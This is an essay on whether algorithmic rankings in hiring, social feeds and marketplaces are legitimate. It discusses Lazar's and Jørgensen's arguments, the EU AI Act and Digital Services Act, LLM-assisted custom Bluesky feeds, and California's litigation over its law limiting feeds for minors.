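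To belong to the age claim, a person must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Applicants can hardly know this, because they get the same email whether the software ranked them low or a person carefully considered and rejected them. Workday's argument that customers used the features differently is reasonable, and may matter a good deal for whether thousands of people can sue together. The court has not decided whether the software discriminates. On 9 March 2027, it will hear the request to break up the age claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

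### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies software for recruiting and selecting people as "high-risk". The category expressly includes software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates, so it covers both which jobs people are shown and which candidates employers are shown. It is less clear whether the category includes a job board's ordinary recommendations.

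Companies that supply such systems must:

- assess and reduce the risks throughout the system's life
- check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination
- keep technical documentation and automatic records
- design the system so that people can oversee it effectively.

Employers who use the systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee them, and tell candidates that the systems are in use. Candidates can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

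These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) explains that the duties themselves haven't changed. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), by a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, argues that the EU has merely bought time. Until December 2027, job seekers must rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law. Some of the Act already applies, including a ban since February 2025 on most software that infers people's emotions at work.

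The Act requires suppliers to look for bias, but doesn't specify whether a ranking should aim for equal exposure, exposure in proportion to merit or equal outcomes. Suppliers therefore have considerable freedom to decide what counts as bias.

It also regulates systems one at a time. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warns that employers have to prevent discrimination across the whole hiring process as well as at each step. Suppose women are 20 percent less likely than equally suitable men to see an advertisement, and those who apply get 25 percent less exposure in the employer's list. A woman's chance of being seen by the recruiter is then 60 percent of a man's (0.8 × 0.75), but if different companies run the two systems, neither would find a gap that large in its own.

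## When steering by ranking is justified

The woman in that example has a complaint about results, because she gets less exposure than an equally suitable man. She might have a second complaint even if the results were fair, since two companies she never chose decide how visible she is, by methods she can't examine. Better rankings would settle the first complaint but not the second, which is the basis of a more general argument against steering by ranking:

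1. Rankings shape significant choices.
2. The people they steer haven't agreed to this and can't see how it works.
3. The ranker's interests differ from theirs.
4. Leaving is costly.
5. So the ranker's power is illegitimate, even when its results are good.

The last step requires the further assumption that nobody should hold this kind of power over people who can neither check nor influence it.

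### Objections to the premises

The best objection to the first premise is that the measured effects are small. Going one place further down Expedia's list costs a shopper the equivalent of $1.92, and Sweden's job suggestions raised employment by 0.4 percentage points. Lazar replies that trivial effects on a billion people add up, that rankings reach into friendship and romance, which liberal states mostly leave alone, and that a single executive may control the rankings. He accepts that platforms have much less power than a state, which can imprison people or send them to war. The premise is more convincing for the people being ranked than for those who look at the ranking, because a driver or a seller can lose a livelihood, while a reader loses little when a post is missing from her feed.

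One objection to the second premise is that people do agree. They accept the terms of service, know roughly that software picks the posts, and come back every day. Supermarkets also don't ask shoppers to consent to their layout. But Lazar points out that one person's refusal may change nothing. If every employer in a city recruits only through the same job board, rejecting its terms doesn't give a job seeker another way to be recruited. And some people never get the chance to refuse. Job applicants deal with the employer and may not know that another company's software scored their applications.

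The third premise is false of some businesses. In Greminger's simulations, ranking hotels purely for revenue gave shoppers about three quarters of the benefit of a ranking designed for them. The premise also fits oddly in the argument, because if the power is illegitimate even when its results are good, a conflict of interest can't be what makes it illegitimate. The conflict matters because it gives people a reason to doubt that good results will last.

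Users who dislike a ranking can often leave it, since X's chronological feed is one tap away and most platforms have rivals. Lazar gives three reasons why this doesn't make the ranking legitimate. First, staying shows acceptance only if the alternatives are acceptable, so a choice between two badly run networks gives neither of them the right to rule. Second, if the existence of a well-run rival were enough, a badly run network would gain legitimacy from its rival's work. Third, equals don't treat each other on "take it or leave it" terms. This third reason can't apply to every business, because a baker sells bread on those terms and no customer feels ruled by him. It applies only when the ranker does something more like governing.

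### Ends, procedure and authority

Lazar thinks platforms often govern, and that governing power must be used for the right ends, through a legitimate procedure, and by someone with the authority to use it. Suppose one person has power over three others and always uses it well. If nothing obliges him to, they live with the risk that he will stop. If he alone decides what "well" means, they aren't his equals and have no say in the rules they live under. So weighing benefits against harms can't justify his power, except perhaps in an emergency.

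Lazar's example is the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions about what people may post. He considers its rulings mostly reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But he thinks it lacks the authority to govern because it exists only by one company's decision. In his view, that authority has to come from the people being governed, through democratic procedures.

He reserves the strictest standards for governing, which means settling and enforcing the rules by which people deal with each other. A targeted advertisement is only meant to sell something. A feed that demotes insults governs how its users treat each other, while a list of hotels governs very little. But the boundary isn't sharp. A travel site that ranks hotels lower for charging less on their own websites is in effect enforcing a rule about prices.

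A legitimate procedure lets people influence the rules, see how the ruler applies them, expect consistent treatment, hold the ruler to account and resist. Lazar observes that law provides some of this by accident. A government that wants people to obey a law has to tell them what it is, and they can then break it in public and invite others to join them. He compares this to insurance, where lucky customers subsidised unlucky ones because insurers couldn't tell them apart. If genetic tests let insurers identify the lucky ones, this unplanned fairness disappears unless someone deliberately restores it. Rankings, unlike laws, work without publicity. A demoted post reaches fewer people whether or not its author knows the rule, so a platform has to make a deliberate effort to be open.

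The philosopher Philip Pettit reaches a similar conclusion more directly. For him, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because her comfort depends on his mood. A platform that can demote any seller for any reason would then dominate even the sellers it has always treated well.

A common objection to Pettit's test is that it condemns too much, since almost anyone could interfere with somebody. Lazar rejects the test partly because he thinks that removing every possibility of interference is neither feasible nor desirable. He aims instead to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. A platform's record is then relevant, because twenty years of fair treatment are evidence that the owner will probably continue to treat people fairly, even though the owner could stop tomorrow.

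In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, a reply to Lazar, Jørgensen (2023) would start with the people subject to power instead of the ruler, and ask which opportunities they must have to avoid oppression. This works better when nobody in particular is in charge. When a cosmetics company outbids an employer for young women's attention, women see fewer job advertisements, though no one decided that they should. It doesn't help to ask who had the right to decide this, but one can still ask what access to vacancies women are entitled to.

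Jørgensen also doubts that law is as open as Lazar suggests. American women could not get credit cards in their own names until 1974 because lenders didn't count them as eligible, though no law forbade them to apply. Some options, such as marriage or a credit record, exist only if an institution recognises them. Others, such as speaking, are hard to block completely. Protesters in China held up blank sheets of paper, and others online got past the censors by posting walls of text that repeated the word "good". Rankings control both kinds of options. TikTok users can write "unalive" to get around a suspected filter, but they can't rank highly unless the system places them there.

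### Whether an unavoidable order needs justifying

Defenders of ranking say that every list needs some order and that most users prefer a ranked one. Lazar agrees that an order is unavoidable but thinks this makes ranking harder to justify. Legislators can leave people alone without judging whether their hobbies or opinions are worthwhile, but a ranker has to favour some posts over others. Jørgensen replies that cities aren't neutral either. A park bench with armrests in the middle suits some people and stops others from lying down. No design suits everyone, but residents can still have a say in which benches the city buys. Platforms can therefore be excused for having an order, since they need one, but not for refusing to explain or discuss it.

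The evidence that users prefer ranked feeds is thin. Twitter users rated ranked tweets only slightly above chronological ones, and they rated ranked political tweets below chronological political tweets. Three quarters of the participants in the seven-week X experiment were already using the ranked feed at the start, but that feed was the default, so they may not have chosen it. Even if users strongly preferred ranking to no ranking, that wouldn't show that they prefer the current formula to one they have never tried.

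### A benevolent ranker and a harmful one

A job board could get people better jobs than any other while its owner lets nobody see how it works. It would have proper ends but fail Lazar's other two standards, and Pettit would regard the owner as another kindly master. Someone who cares only about results would not object to it.

Whether steering is justified depends largely on what people are unable to inspect. If the code is secret but researchers can run a randomised trial like Sweden's, the public can know that the job board works without knowing how. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. If nobody can check the results either, job seekers have only the owner's word that the board serves their interests.

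However, the board's owner could change the ranking at any time, whereas aspirin's formula stays the same. Researchers would therefore have to keep repeating the trial, and somebody other than the owner would need the power to act on the findings. With both safeguards, keeping the code secret seems a fairly minor fault for most users. It is still a serious one for an applicant who suspects discrimination, because a good average result doesn't show how the ranking treated her.

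Suppose a man chooses one of several feeds despite an accurate warning that it will keep him up until two in the morning and make him more anxious. The company may deserve criticism for offering the feed, as a tobacco company does for selling cigarettes, but he has little basis for complaining that it controls him without his consent.

If he changes his mind in June and finds that he can't stop scrolling, his agreement in March no longer justifies much. It also doesn't bind anyone else. His friends may feel they have to join him, as in the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found on TikTok, and the people whose posts the feed hides never agreed to anything.

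Consent can make a harmful ranking legitimate towards the person who gave it, but good results alone don't give the ranker a right to decide. How much more the ranker needs depends on the stakes. For a list of hotels, good results and a decent rival site are probably enough. For a system that determines who gets work, or what a country argues about, people can reasonably demand outside checks, a way to contest decisions and some influence over the rules.

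### Disclosure and feeds without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act addresses some of these demands. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the screen where the recommendations appear. Article 38 requires the very largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling.

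A list of main parameters can be accurate but not very informative. Article 27 doesn't require platforms to publish numerical weights, and without them a user can't tell which of two posts her feed would put first.

A feed without profiling can rank videos by popularity instead of showing them chronologically. TikTok's version, for example, shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. Such a feed protects the viewer's privacy, but the simulation by Morini and colleagues suggests that ranking by popularity could make things worse for little-known creators.

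Courts have begun to enforce the rules. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled on a complaint against Meta by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but users had trouble finding them, and the apps kept returning to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to make these feeds easy to reach and to keep the user's choice. Meta said it would appeal. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has used the Act to obtain binding commitments from the Chinese marketplace AliExpress, including some on the transparency of its recommendations. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Act, partly because of its highly personalised recommender system.

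Controls help only people who know about them. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44 percent didn't know that it had a "Not interested" button. The researchers also tested the button on simulated accounts that had watched many videos on one topic, and clicking it repeatedly removed 88 percent of the recommendations on that topic from the home page. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found in 2022 that the same button prevented only 11 percent of unwanted recommendations on volunteers' real accounts. The two studies measured success differently, and years of varied viewing may make a real person's recommendations harder to change than those of a simulated account focused on one topic.

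Even fewer people may change the whole feed. Most people on X keep the default, even though the chronological feed is easy to find, so the default determines what most of them see. This low use doesn't prove that the option fails, because some people may have tried the chronological feed and preferred the ranked one.

Article 27 partly addresses the complaint that people can't see how a ranking works, and Article 38 makes it easier for readers to leave one. Neither changes what the company maximises in the feed that most people keep. They also do little for sellers and video makers, who can't change which feed their customers or viewers use.

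### Feeds that users describe in their own words

Language models allow a more ambitious kind of control, in which a user describes the feed she wants and software builds it. The social network Bluesky lets outsiders create feeds for its users, and tens of thousands are already available. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that the main obstacle is now people's difficulty in saying what they want, rather than the technology. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered how much sarcasm she can tolerate until she sees too much of it in her feed.

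The researchers tested a remedy on 400 people. Everyone first wrote a description of their ideal feed. A language model then interviewed a randomly chosen group. It asked what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and which qualities would make a post welcome or unwelcome. It also suggested examples and raised cases they had overlooked. The other group received similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone. The system then used each description to select and rank real Bluesky posts.

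Forty-eight percent of those interviewed preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29 percent preferred the first, and 23 percent were neutral. Interviewees also rated more of the new feed's posts as desired and fewer as undesired. People who revised their descriptions on their own were split almost evenly between their old and new feeds, so good questions helped more than a second chance to think. The interview helped most when the first description had left out a person's more specific or unusual preferences, and participants didn't find it significantly more tiring or frustrating.

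The comparison was with people's own first attempts, so it doesn't show that they would prefer these feeds to a commercial feed based on years of data about their behaviour. It also recorded what people thought of the posts on reflection, not whether they would still be using the feed a month later. The interviewer also steers users somewhat, since they are more likely to ask for things it suggests.

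Still, this safeguard goes further than disclosure. The user has asked for the ranking, can read the description that governs it, and has replaced the company's objective with her own. This addresses the lack of agreement and, if the company follows her description, the conflict of interest. But the people whose posts she doesn't see have no more say than before, and she may still depend on the platform, which can stop supporting custom feeds.

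### California's limits on feeds for minors

California restricts personalised feeds instead of relying on users to change them. Senate Bill 976, passed in 2024, applies to feeds that select or order other users' posts using information about the viewer or her device. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the main rules. A company may show such a feed to someone it knows to be under 18 only with a parent's verified consent. It must limit the child to an hour of the feed a day unless the parent changes the limit, and let the parent choose a default feed that uses no information about the child except age. Search results based only on the search terms don't count as personalised feeds, and neither do posts from creators the child has expressly asked to see. From January 2027, companies will also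 have to follow state rules for working out which users are minors.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged the law first. Courts left the feed rules in place but blocked several other parts, including limits on notifications and a default that hid like counts. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) reports the appeals court's September 2025 decision. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately over their own feeds.

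On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed rules. Later that month he also refused to suspend them during the companies' appeal, finding that the companies hadn't shown they would suffer irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September, the companies pressed the appeals court to suspend the rules, as MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports. The appeal was still pending on 6 November, according to Rijo's *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (2026). California could enforce the rules in the meantime. Davila's decision was preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could still show that the rules are unconstitutional.

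### Is recommending a form of speech?

The companies argue that their recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that platforms that apply their own content standards resemble newspaper editors, who express something by choosing and arranging other people's words. YouTube argues, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that its recommendations express its view of what is "relevant, valuable, and appropriate for each particular user".

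Calvert (2026) agrees with the companies in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*. He thinks engineers make an editorial choice when they design a system to show people what will interest them. He sees no good reason to protect the judgement that a post is bad but not the judgement that it is interesting, and he points out that real feeds combine both kinds of judgement.

The Supreme Court had expressly left open the case of feeds that respond only to how users behave. Davila held that the companies' feeds weren't expressive because the companies decide only that people should see whatever will interest them, and use a formula to determine what that is. If someone's feed is full of cat videos, he wrote, this has nothing to do with whether the company's executives like cats. He called the feed "a mirror" of users' own perceived interests. He treated content moderation as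 a separate process that the law doesn't regulate. The privacy group EPIC (2026) had similarly argued in a brief supporting California that profiling people's behaviour isn't expression.

A mirror is a poor comparison for a system like X's, which marks down an author's second post and gives replies more weight than likes. Companies choose these rules, and different rules would produce different feeds. But a company can make a choice without expressing a message, as an airline does when it changes its boarding order. Nobody scrolling through X could tell from the posts that the company values replies. Davila's narrower point, that aiming for engagement doesn't by itself express a message, is therefore stronger than his metaphor. Calvert's best reply is that the companies' own standards also affect the order, and it may matter a good deal how far a court can separate those standards from the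 goal of engagement.

Winning could also expose the companies to lawsuits. In 2024 another federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over a child's death to proceed against TikTok. It reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so the law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post did not cover them.

Teenagers also have speech rights, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other organisations have asked the appeals court to consider how the law restricts what young people can find (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*). Davila's answer, that teenagers can still search, is weak because people can't search for something they have never heard of. TikTok makes the same point, saying that Americans uploaded more than seven billion videos in 2025 and that no one could sift through them all.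 In doing so, the company accepts the critics' first premise, that the ranking determines much of what people see. Besides searching, however, teenagers can still follow creators and see recommendations that don't use their personal data.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the appeals court that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). Without a randomised trial on teenagers to measure that effect, the law is a precaution. Its one-hour limit matches the 60-minute default that TikTok already sets for users under 18, and in TikTok's own test a time-limit tool barely reduced use. California's limit might work better because only a parent can change it.

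The law makes up for the teenager's lack of agreement by requiring a parent's consent, which isn't the same as the teenager's own. It also removes the burden of leaving the personalised feed, because the feed is off by default. But once a parent agrees, the company can rank posts as it did before, with the same objective. The law also doesn't protect adults.

### A say in the rules

Lazar would deny that obeying regulations is enough to give a platform authority. An elected legislature can authorise some of what a platform does to the legislature's own constituents, but California's voters can't authorise a company to govern users in Brazil. He also thinks people should have a say within a system that plays a large part in their lives, even if the state regulates it well, just as good employment law doesn't settle how much power a boss should have.

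None of the three safeguards gives this kind of say to the people being ranked. The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closer, but only for drivers, couriers and others whose work a platform organises. Governments often publish draft rules and invite comments before adopting them. A platform could do the same with major changes to its ranking, giving the people who depend on it time to object. It would have to keep some details from spammers, but it could still ask hotel owners whether charging less on other sites should lower their ranking.
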